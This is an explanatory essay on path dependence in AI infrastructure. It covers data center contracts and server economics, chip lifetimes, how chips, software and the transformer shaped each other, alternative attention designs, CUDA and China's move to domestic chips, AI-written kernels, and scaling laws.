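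Power contracts can commit data center owners for decades. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation Energy planned to restart. A company that no longer needs the power can often resell it, so it may lose only the difference between the contract price and the market price.

A grid connection is hard to resell because it serves one site. The utility may need to build substations and power lines before the data center opens, and its other customers would have to pay for them if the data center never used them. To address this risk, Ohio's utility regulator approved terms in 2025 that require large new data centers supplied by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

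| Commitment | How long it lasts | What the company can do if its plans change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and networks | Six years in Alphabet's accounts | Run other models, rent them out or sell them |
| Buildings | Seven to 40 years in Alphabet's accounts | Install different equipment |
| Grid connections | Up to 12 years of minimum payments in the Ohio example | Find another large electricity user for the site |
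| Power contracts | 20 years in Microsoft's nuclear deal | Resell the power |
| Leases | 15 to 19 years at Oracle, up to 30 for some of Meta's | Sublet, or pay to leave |
| Project debt | Up to 20 years of support from Meta at Hyperion | Find another tenant, or compensate the bondholders |

The servers, the part most specific to AI, have the shortest lives in the table. The longest commitments are mostly to land, buildings and electricity.

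Power plants can also outlast the reason for building them. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the ways AI could amplify environmental harm. A gas plant built for a data center would be one example if it kept selling electricity for decades after the first servers were removed.

### Why owners keep unprofitable servers running

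Suppose a company buys a server for $30,000 and rents it out around the clock for three years, or 26,280 hours. The purchase price works out to $1.14 an hour. Electricity, cooling and maintenance cost another $0.60 an hour, for a total of $1.74.

If the rental price is $1.00 an hour, nobody will buy a server like this, because they would lose $0.74 an hour. But a company that already owns one should keep it running. It has spent the $30,000 whether or not the server runs, so it only has to compare the rental price with the running cost of $0.60 an hour. At $1.00, the server brings in about $3,500 a year more than it costs to run. The owner has a reason to switch it off only when the rental price falls below $0.60.

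At any price between $0.60 and $1.74, then, owners keep running their old servers but nobody orders new ones. A fall in prices could stop construction within months while barely reducing the amount of AI in use. The owner in this example keeps running the servers because the past expense no longer affects the decision. This differs from the sunk cost fallacy, in which people keep spending because they can't accept a loss.

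Bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily take the server out of use either. If buyers expected the price to stay at $1.00 for two more years, the server would bring in about $7,000 above its running costs. Someone might pay the failed company's creditors several thousand dollars for it and could make a profit at a price that bankrupted the first owner.

An owner may replace a server that still covers its running costs if space or electricity is scarce. When a site has no spare power, an old server takes up capacity that a newer one could use to do much more work. Early replacement is more likely if the owner can sell the old server to someone who has power to spare.

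### Railways, electricity, fiber and chips

Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that earlier infrastructure booms ruined many investors but left society with something useful. American railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873, but track laid in the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors over $2 billion, but generating plants from that period had useful lives of 40 to 50 years. Several telecom companies went bankrupt in the early 2000s, but much of the fiber-optic cable they laid in the 1990s still carries internet traffic.

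Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips last only one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and better ones soon make them obsolete. In a hypothetical bust in 2027, a data center full of two-year-old H100s (an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022) would be "comparatively worthless". New companies could not challenge the leaders by buying old chips cheaply, and only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough cash to keep buying new ones.

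Kshirsagar also expects cloud companies to keep more of the gains from their infrastructure than railroads and utilities did, whether the boom ends in a bust or in lasting profits. Regulators eventually limited what railroads and utilities could charge. A railroad also could not see which farms were most profitable, and it would have struggled to run a farm itself. Farmers and manufacturers therefore kept much of what they gained from cheap transport and power. A cloud company can see which AI applications its customers use most, and it often sells competing software.

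This second part of the argument does not depend on how long chips last. If cloud companies keep more of the gains, they may earn enough to pay for the construction, which earlier infrastructure owners often failed to do. But Kshirsagar's assumption that the four companies have a "massive, continuous free cash flow" looks weaker after the third quarter of 2026, when at least three of them spent more cash than their businesses brought in, although they are still very profitable.

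### How long an AI chip stays useful

Kshirsagar's figure of one to three years is well below the six years in Alphabet's accounts, but neither figure establishes how long servers stay useful. Alphabet says in its financial statements that useful lives are managers' estimates and that actual results could differ materially. These estimates have a large effect on reported profit. Writing off $33 billion of servers, roughly what Alphabet bought in one quarter, costs $5.5 billion a year over six years and $11 billion a year over three. Managers therefore have some incentive to choose a longer life, though auditors review the choice.

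A better test is how quickly the rental value of an old chip falls toward its running cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If rental prices followed this trend exactly, a chip would lose about a third of its rental value every year, since 1 ÷ 1.49 is about 0.67.

Suppose that the $30,000 server rents for $2.90 an hour when new, still costs $0.60 an hour to run, and is always in use. Its owner switches it off when the rental price falls to $0.60 an hour.

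| Yearly fall in the rental price | When the owner switches it off | Total earned above running costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | After 7.1 years | $53,000 |
| 33% | After 4.0 years | $30,000 |
| 50% | After 2.3 years | $17,000 |

At the 33% rate, the server lasts four years, longer than Kshirsagar's range but shorter than Alphabet's estimate, and just pays for itself, not counting interest. But this result depends heavily on the rate, and there are good reasons to expect either a faster or a slower decline.

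Old chips may lose value faster than gains in raw speed suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that new chips can improve much more at running models than in raw speed. Performance per dollar also rises unevenly. It barely changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became the majority of new purchases. An owner's chips may therefore lose little value for a year or more, then lose value suddenly.

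A shortage, however, keeps old chips valuable, because customers who can't get new ones may pay well for them. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

In June 2025, Amazon's cloud business cut its standard rental price for H100 servers by 44%, about two years after it began offering them. That is an average decline of roughly 25% a year. In January 2026, it raised the price of reserved time on the newer H200 by about 15%. One company's list prices are weak evidence about the whole market, but these don't suggest that chips become worthless after two years.

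Three years may be a fair limit on how long a chip is a good choice for training the most advanced models, but owners will probably want to keep it running longer, at least while computing power is scarce. A bust would end the scarcity, and old chips would then lose value much faster. Kshirsagar's three-year estimate is therefore more plausible for the aftermath of a bust, which is the essay's main focus, than for the market of 2026.

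### What would be left after a bust

Even if the chips were worthless, a bust would leave buildings, cooling systems, substations and power lines. The cable laid during the fiber boom lasted much longer than the electronics that sent light through it, so telecom companies could replace the electronics and carry far more traffic on the same cable. A new owner could likewise fill an old data center with better chips without waiting for a grid connection.

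This would be less than the railways left behind. Judging by Alphabet's investment, perhaps a third of the money goes into long-lived structures. The new owner would also have to buy chips before using the building for computing, whereas a bankrupt railroad came with usable track and decades-old locomotives that still ran. Kshirsagar is right that little of the computing power would last long.

Models might last longer than chips. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could remain useful after this boom. Their files cost almost nothing to copy and don't wear out. They would also preserve some of the value of the money spent on training, value that would not appear in a bankrupt data center's accounts. But models, like chips, lose value when better ones appear, and people still need chips to run them.

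If computing hardware lasts only a few years, a bust would leave less equipment to keep AI on its present course. A railway could keep serving the same route for 40 years after its investors lost their money, but a data center company that couldn't afford new chips would gradually lose its ability to compete. The remaining buyers could choose a different technology for the next generation of hardware.

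### Buying the fleet again

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is very new. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The share under a year old was therefore about 78% (1 − 1/4.6), or higher if owners retired some older chips during the year.

The share was about 62% when measured by raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales grew steadily at that rate, chips from the last two years would make up 84% of all the computing power ever sold.

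A company can change most of its equipment in a couple of years without scrapping anything. If Alphabet or Microsoft ordered only a different kind of chip from now on, the old kind could soon be a small part of its fleet. The utilities Hughes studied could never do this, because their generating stations lasted for decades.

But the fleet is young mainly because it is growing, and only partly because companies replace old servers. If growth stopped, companies would need to replace only a sixth of their servers each year if servers last six years, or a quarter if they last four. In a downturn, owners might also keep their servers longer, as the sunk-cost example suggests. New orders therefore offer the best chance to change course when the industry is expanding quickly, which is also when its leaders have the least reason to change.

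Companies also decide what to buy well before the equipment arrives. Alphabet's $924 billion of future purchases probably includes some of its next generation of servers. A contract may let the buyer change the design or quantity, perhaps for a fee, but anyone who wants to influence the purchase should begin before the buyer signs.

Replacing all the chips in a data center might change very little if each generation has to run the existing software and fit the existing racks and cooling systems. Railways similarly kept Stephenson's gauge after all the original track was gone. Because the equipment is short-lived, owners have frequent chances to switch, but switching may still be expensive each time.

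### Committed to AI, or to heavy computing?

An AI data center is more specialized than a warehouse and less specialized than an oil refinery. Its servers use a lot of electricity in a small space, so it needs stronger power supplies and cooling than an ordinary data center. But owners can also use the building for scientific simulations, computer graphics, or neural networks that aren't transformers, and they can switch a server from one model to another by loading different software.

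IG Farben had few other uses for its plant at Leuna when the gasoline market collapsed. An owner of AI servers has more choices, such as moving them from chatbots to drug research or renting them to a competitor. As long as bondholders and landlords get paid, they generally have little reason to care which neural networks the servers run.

These other uses would have to be large enough to matter. Schön and colleagues cite a 2024 McKinsey projection that global demand for data center capacity would grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. AI would account for around 70% of the capacity, and generative AI for roughly 40% of the demand. That leaves between 51 and 66 gigawatts for everything other than AI, about equal to total demand in 2023.

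If the projection is roughly right, other kinds of computing could take over only a few unwanted AI data centers. An owner who gave up on AI would struggle to find enough work for the equipment, but one who gave up only on the transformer could keep using it, provided that the replacement ran well on the same machines and needed as much computing. The spending therefore commits companies much more strongly to AI in general than to any one model design.

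A new kind of model that did the same work with a tenth of the computing power could leave data center owners with more capacity than they could rent out, along with leases and debts that assumed high demand. Customers might instead use ten times as much AI, which would keep the data centers full. Owners with spare capacity would have good reason to adopt the new design, because a rival could undercut them if they refused. But they would also have a reason to promote uses that need a lot of computing, such as larger models or agents that work for hours.

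The buildings also commit their owners to a place. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A company can ship its servers abroad if export rules allow it, but it can't move a substation or a 20-year lease. Local opposition or a new electricity rule can therefore affect the owner of a finished data center more than a company still choosing a site.

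## Chips, software and the transformer

Any new chips a cloud company buys have to run the software and models it already uses. Since 2017, chips, software and transformers have come to fit each other closely. This makes AI faster and cheaper, but it also means that new chips and model designs start at a disadvantage, even if they are better.

### How the parts came to fit

Nvidia designed its graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, which repeat the same few calculations for millions of pixels. In 2007 it released CUDA, a set of programming tools that let people use the chips for other work, and by 2012 researchers were training neural networks on GPUs. Google began using its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 2015. Both kinds of chip are very good at multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers).

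The transformer suited these chips from the start. It represents each token as a list of numbers. During training, it can stack the lists for a whole passage into one matrix and multiply that by a matrix of weights, the numbers the model learns. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and use it 1,000 times. This keeps the chip calculating, because fetching a weight takes much longer than multiplying by it. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, which processed tokens one after another. Each step needed the result of the step before, so the chip spent much of its time waiting.

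The transformer relates tokens to each other through a calculation called attention. For each token, the model computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score s for each pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

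Finally, the model uses these weights to average the values. Attention is therefore two large matrix multiplications with a softmax in between. A passage of 8,192 tokens produces a table of about 67 million scores, and doubling the passage's length quadruples the number of scores.

Programmers have spent years making this calculation faster. FlashAttention, which first appeared in 2022, works through the table in small blocks, so the chip never has to store all of it. The serving program vLLM, which runs models for many users at once, saves the keys and values from earlier in a conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Both are free, so a developer whose new model uses standard attention benefits from all this work without paying for it.

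Chip designers then began to build for transformers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain what Nvidia calls a second-generation Transformer Engine. Softmax was a harder problem because the parts of a chip that multiply matrices can't compute the exponentials it requires. *LENS* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between using chip area for softmax and using it for more matrix multiplication.

For a while, Nvidia prioritized matrix multiplication over exponentials. Between its H100 and B200 chips, peak matrix speed rose from 1 to 2.25 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second), but the number of units that compute exponentials stayed the same, according to the project page for *FlashAttention-4*. The matrix units therefore had to wait for softmax, which uses exponentials, to finish. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) redesigned the attention software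 to reduce the waiting. Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials in Blackwell Ultra, the next version of the chip, which made low-precision processing about 35% faster. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) then improved the B200's performance by another 7.3% with better software.

Hughes would have called softmax a reverse salient and these fixes conservative inventions, because they all improve the existing system. The faster exponentials are much less useful to a model design that doesn't use softmax.

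### Why a more efficient design can run slower

Suppose a rival design needs 40% fewer operations than a transformer to do the same work. The transformer's software is good enough to reach 50% of the chip's peak speed, but the rival's reaches only 25%. The running time is

time = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak reached)

If a chip's peak speed is one operation per unit of time, a transformer that needs 100 operations and runs at 50% of peak speed takes 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 units of time. A rival that needs 60 operations but runs at 25% of peak speed takes 60 ÷ 0.25 = 240 units, which is 20% longer despite needing 40% fewer operations.

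| Share of peak speed the rival reaches | Running time compared with the transformer |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 20% longer |
| 30% | The same |
| 40% | 25% shorter |
| 50% | 40% shorter |

To close the gap, someone has to write new kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a particular chip), add the design to serving programs such as vLLM, and pay for training runs large enough to show that it works.

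Suppose that all this costs $20 million, gets the rival to 40% of peak speed, and has to be done again after a year because new chips have come out. A developer that spends $50 million a year on computing would save $12.5 million, which is less than the cost. Two such developers would save $25 million between them, so the work would be worth doing if they shared it. But each would prefer to wait for the other to do the work and publish the code. A developer that spends $1 billion a year would save $250 million, so it has no reason to wait.

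The numbers above are invented, but software can make that much difference. In *FlyWheel*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attention on Google's TPUs. FlashAttention-3 had reached 75% of peak speed on Nvidia's H100, but two leading attention kernels for TPUs reached between 18% and 73% of the hardware's limit. The team's new kernels reached up to 81% of peak. They also made Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention, run up to 3.61 times as fast when processing a prompt.

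Before this work, comparing the two designs on a TPU would also have meant comparing their software. But Bao and colleagues also made standard attention up to 1.8 times as fast as the better of the two earlier kernels. A rival often has to catch up with a leader whose software is improving too. The gains for a whole model were smaller, at most 1.56 times for processing long prompts, because attention is only part of the computation.

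### What the alternatives give up

Full attention, the standard kind, needs the key and value of every earlier token. If each is a list of 128 numbers, the two hold 256 numbers per token, or 256 million for a text of a million tokens. A large model stores many such sets.

Linear attention replaces them with one table of fixed size, S. In the simplest version, the model updates the table for each new token and reads from it using the token's query:

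S ← S + kᵀv,  output = qS

Here q, k and v are the token's query, key and value, written as rows, and kᵀ is the key turned into a column. If each has 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, however long the text is. But all the tokens share those entries, so they interfere with each other. Gated DeltaNet reduces the interference by checking what the table already returns for a key and adding only a correction. State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size summary of the text, which they update with equations that engineers developed for systems that change over time.

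A fixed-size summary makes it hard to retrieve one exact detail from a long text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) concludes that this has limited the commercial use of linear attention, because tasks such as completing code require a model to pick out particular tokens. Newer versions of linear attention regain some of this ability.

Sparse attention keeps the individual tokens but compares each query with only some of them. It fails when the selection misses a token that matters. Hybrids combine methods, usually with one that needs less compute in most layers and full attention in the rest.

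Most language models write one token at a time, but a text diffusion model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and improves many positions at once over several rounds. In its developers' 2025 tests, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), performed about as well as Meta's similarly sized Llama 3. The developers later made and released a 100-billion-parameter version by converting an ordinary language model. LLaDA is a transformer, so text diffusion may replace writing one token at a time without replacing the transformer. Serving software would need changes, though, because the model can revise any part of a passage.

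### What developers have found at scale

Models that use no attention at all are still small. Mamba, Hyena and RWKV models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Kimi K3, a hybrid model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

Hybrids of linear and full attention have done well in direct comparisons. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) trained models of each design with various amounts of compute and fitted a curve to each design's results. At equal training compute, hybrids consistently beat models that used only full attention. With large amounts of compute, even a hybrid with seven linear layers for each full-attention layer performed well. In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's researchers trained competing designs on 1.4 trillion tokens each, and a hybrid with three linear layers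 for each full-attention layer beat full attention on both short and long texts. Both papers tested their own designs, but this kind of comparison can separate a design's merit from its popularity.

MiniMax's experience is a reason for caution. The Chinese company combined linear and full attention in its early models, but went back to full attention in every layer of M2. Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that although small hybrids looked as good as full attention on the standard tests, larger ones were clearly worse at reasoning that connects several facts. The team created a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but couldn't tell whether a still larger model would have other weaknesses.

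Sun, who led M2's pretraining, also blamed immature software. Many linear designs left much of a GPU's capacity unused and were more sensitive to rounding errors. Linear attention should need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but only once programmers solve problems such as how to save and reuse earlier parts of a conversation.

MiniMax's next model, M3, moved to sparse attention, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. M4, released in December 2026, also uses it. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said only about 0.2% of the data enters M4's calculations, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

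Other developers have moved in the same direction. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 model releases. None of the six from 2022–2023 were hybrids, compared with nine of the 25 from 2024–2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. They also listed the designs of 11 leading open-weight models, including these seven:

| Model | Parameters | How its layers use earlier text |
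| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Three linear layers for each full-attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | Three linear layers for each full-attention layer |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Two kinds of compressed attention |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 60 layers use only recent text, and ten use all of it |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | Sparse attention throughout |
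| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 57 sparse layers and three full-attention layers |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | Full attention throughout |

Nearly all of the 11 come from Chinese developers. American companies publish less about the design of their best models, but two of their open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, are also hybrids.

### Merit, escape or lock-in?

AI researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the best. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the transformer won this way because GPUs made it the easiest option.

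This doesn't explain why hybrids keep some attention. All 11 of the models that Tan and colleagues list can still look up individual tokens, even though their developers want to save computing power and have the resources to write their own kernels. The best explanation for attention's survival is that it preserves details that a summary of fixed size would lose on any chip.

Full attention in every layer, on the other hand, looks like a habit that developers are gradually giving up. In MiniMax-M3, only 5% of the layers use it. Software slowed the change, as Sun's account shows, but by no more than a year or two. Developers choose a design again for each major model, so they can leave an old design without scrapping much.

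Some developers are also trying to convert finished models, which would be even cheaper. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports changing full attention to sparse attention within about a hundred training steps, and *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) converts models into hybrids. MiniMax had less success converting a model to sliding-window attention, which uses only recent text. Performance fell as texts got longer, apparently because the model had learned early in training to rely on distant tokens.

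Developers also help each other switch. Kimi K3's linear layers did not work well with the usual way of saving conversations, so Moonshot wrote new code and gave it to vLLM. *Kimi Linear* had said that no such changes would be needed. Moonshot has also published its attention kernels, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A smaller company can now use a similar design without paying for all the work Moonshot did.

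Developers are moving away from full attention but are still committed to matrix multiplication, and this is the strongest evidence of lock-in. The alternatives that have succeeded are ones that researchers managed to express as matrix multiplication. Mamba's second version has a form that chips can calculate in large blocks, like attention. Bao and colleagues sped up one awkward step of Gated DeltaNet by turning it into eight matrix multiplications. Designs that can't be rewritten this way have never been tried at the same scale, so nobody knows whether chips built for them would have made them better than the transformer.

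### CUDA and rival chips

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. PyTorch code describes a calculation without specifying how a particular chip should do it, and software underneath translates it for the chip. On Nvidia's chips, that software is CUDA. A simple model may therefore run on another company's chip with few changes.

The gateway works less well for custom kernels, for software that coordinates thousands of chips, and for tools for finding faults. A new model design usually needs custom kernels, and researchers often write them for Nvidia's chips first, so an unusual design is at a particular disadvantage on a less common chip.

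How much work it takes to move code from Nvidia's GPUs depends on the new chip. AMD's GPUs are broadly similar to Nvidia's, and its tools can convert much CUDA code automatically. TPUs differ more. Bao and colleagues explain that a TPU holds one matrix in place while another streams through it, so the arrangement of the data matters a lot. It is also relatively weak at everything except matrix multiplication, and it relies on a compiler (a program that translates code for a chip) to keep its parts busy at the same time. One of FlashAttention-4's tricks for saving work on GPUs gave no benefit on the TPU that Bao and colleagues tested.

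The largest developers have switched anyway, at least in part. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips. If switching costs $100 million and another chip reduces computing costs by 20%, the switch pays for itself within a year for any company that spends more than $500 million a year on computing. So CUDA hasn't locked in the biggest buyers, though it gives them a reason to keep some Nvidia chips. It locks in universities and small companies much more, because they can't spread the cost of switching over as much computing.

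### China's forced switch

American export controls have made Chinese developers try to switch away from Nvidia's chips, which few would have chosen to do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it still bars Nvidia's best, the Blackwell and Rubin generations. In 2026 it allowed sales of the older H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, but China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that American conditions have complicated shipments and that Beijing is reluctant to buy.

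By July 2026, Chinese companies held more than half of China's AI chip market, though Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). The head of Huawei says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

Chinese chips have been more successful at running models than at training them. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) describes the use of Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model after its main training. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips and reports that more laboratories were trying the chips for earlier phases of training. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because thousands of chips have to work together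 for weeks, and small errors can accumulate.

One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend would add at least 50% to a project's time and cost, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). Much of the added cost probably comes from rewriting code and retraining engineers. If so, a second project on the same chips should cost less.

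Chinese companies have reasons other than lock-in to buy Nvidia chips. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Chinese companies expected to supply about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for more than five million. Even if switching from Nvidia took no money or effort, Chinese suppliers could meet at most 70% of that demand, and the rest would have to come from abroad or go unmet. Nvidia's best chips are also faster, so some buyers would prefer them whatever software they used.

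The switch has not been completely forced, either. Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia, and other Chinese companies have sought similar deals. New American rules in November 2026 will restrict access to overseas data centers as well as to chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

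Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch to its Ascend chips. It wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). It has also written a plug-in that lets vLLM run on its chips. The plug-in may be one reason running models has moved to Chinese chips faster than training has. The other likely reason is that running a model demands less of the hardware, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

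The Chinese case suggests that CUDA is a serious obstacle but not a permanent one. After four years of export controls, and with heavy state support, Chinese developers can run leading models on domestic chips and are starting to train on them. Without the controls, many would probably have stayed with Nvidia. In Arthur's model, removing the leading technology gives its rival the adopters it needs to improve, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that the controls are helping Chinese chipmakers in this way.

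The chip shortage has also helped to weaken commitment to existing model designs. Yan said that limited computing power was the biggest constraint on M4, and MiniMax responded by redesigning the whole system, including its attention mechanism.

### Code that AI writes

Rewriting kernels used to require scarce specialists, but AI can now do much of the work. This work suits AI because a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi team reported that an early version of Kimi K3 had done most of the team's kernel optimization in the late stages of the model's development. The team also tested several models by giving each up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, including some for a non-Nvidia GPU.

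In the earlier example, a developer that could save $12.5 million a year had no reason to spend $20 million on tuning. If AI cut the cost of tuning to $5 million, the developer would gain $7.5 million in the first year. Cheaper code therefore helps small developers most, since the largest ones could already afford to switch.

Kimi K3 also wrote MiniTriton, a compiler that matched or beat the widely used Triton on the tasks MiniTriton supports. But MiniTriton produces instructions for Nvidia's chips, and according to the research notes *Kimi K3*, its makers call it a demonstration, not a product. It shows that AI can rebuild a complicated layer of software, which a new chip company needs to do, but the same ability helps Nvidia improve CUDA. AI models have probably been trained on more code for CUDA than for Trainium or Ascend, which may make them better at writing CUDA code.

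The cost of testing is harder to reduce. MiniMax discovered serious rounding problems in one of its models only during large-scale training, and a kernel that passes every small test can still cause such problems. A developer that moves to a new design or chip still has to pay for large training runs to find out whether everything works together. AI-written code also can't relieve a shortage of chips.

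Relying on AI to write software could also create a new kind of path dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that control over the means of producing software becomes more important as AI takes over the work. A company that used an AI model to escape from CUDA might then depend on that model's developer to maintain the new code. The risk is smaller if good open-weight models are available, because the company can keep its own copy. Kimi K3 is one such model, and it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the Kimi team's kernel tests.

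## How a research paradigm narrows the search

Somebody has to think an unusual model design is worth trying before anyone pays to tune software for it. Most AI researchers share a view of which problems matter and which methods deserve effort. This shared view saves them from trying everything, but it can leave a good idea untested for years.

### Paradigms and trajectories

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi called this kind of shared view a technological paradigm, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigms. Microprocessor makers, for instance, agreed on what a microprocessor was and worked on making it smaller and more powerful. Dosi called the resulting line of improvements a trajectory.

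In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) divides the history of AI by the methods that most researchers used. Until the late 1980s, they tried to reproduce human reasoning with explicit rules. They improved systems such as MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, by getting more knowledge from experts and writing it down as rules. This was slow, and the systems handled ambiguity badly. Researchers turned to statistical methods that learn from data in the 1990s, and to large neural networks in the 2010s. Since then, they have looked for better models mainly by scaling up parameters, data and compute.

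Moggi argues that this rule concentrates the industry. Extra compute does little good without more data and a model design that can use both, so a company benefits from having all three. The companies that can afford this build better models, which bring in users and money to build the next ones. Moggi expects a few companies to keep their lead in building the most advanced models unless scaling becomes less effective or governments change who can get compute and data. Companies that build applications on these models would still face much competition.

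The argument is mostly theoretical. It assumes that researchers look at little besides scaling and that models improve because training runs get bigger. Others have gathered evidence on both assumptions.

### How belief in scale took hold

For decades, neural networks worked slightly worse than rival methods. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) describes how their supporters came to think the networks had simply been too small. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. It ran on two Nvidia graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom and made 40% fewer errors than the best conventional system. Until about 2014, a typical project used no more than eight chips. But the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.

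Sutskever helped found OpenAI in 2015. Sam Altman, another founder, later described the company's belief that bigger networks would keep getting better as "religious". OpenAI trained a series of increasingly large language models, and in 2020 its researchers used them to test this belief.

OpenAI believed in scaling before the best evidence for it existed, and that belief influenced which experiments it paid for. A lab with the same budget but a belief in another method would have produced different evidence. But if performance had stopped improving as the models grew, OpenAI's expensive experiments would have refuted its belief.

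### A curve that investors can use

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 1/10 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 1/5 gives 1.61. Developers average the loss over many tokens. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

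A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the resources used in training. In its simplest form, the OpenAI team's law for compute was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. The team found that α was about 0.05, so using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The relationship between loss and compute is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a developer can train several small models, draw the line through their results and extend it to estimate the loss of a much larger model.

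Suppose that a $1 million training run reaches a loss of 3.00, and that compute costs the same per unit at every scale.

| Cost of the run | Predicted loss | Improvement over the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 3.00 | |
| $10 million | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| $100 million | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| $1 billion | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before and brings a slightly smaller improvement. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20). But an investor can see the predicted results before paying for the largest run. A company seeking $1 billion can show its small runs and the trend line fitted to them, while someone with a new learning method may have only one promising result. The new method could have a higher expected payoff and still be much harder to budget for.

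Altman wrote in February 2025 that developers can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". MacKenzie points out that Altman also described intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used, which means diminishing returns. Companies may keep spending because they expect the best model to win most of the market, or because they hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to something much more capable. A scaling law can't show whether either will happen, because it predicts loss, and an 11% fall in loss could let a model do a new kind of work or make a difference that customers hardly notice.

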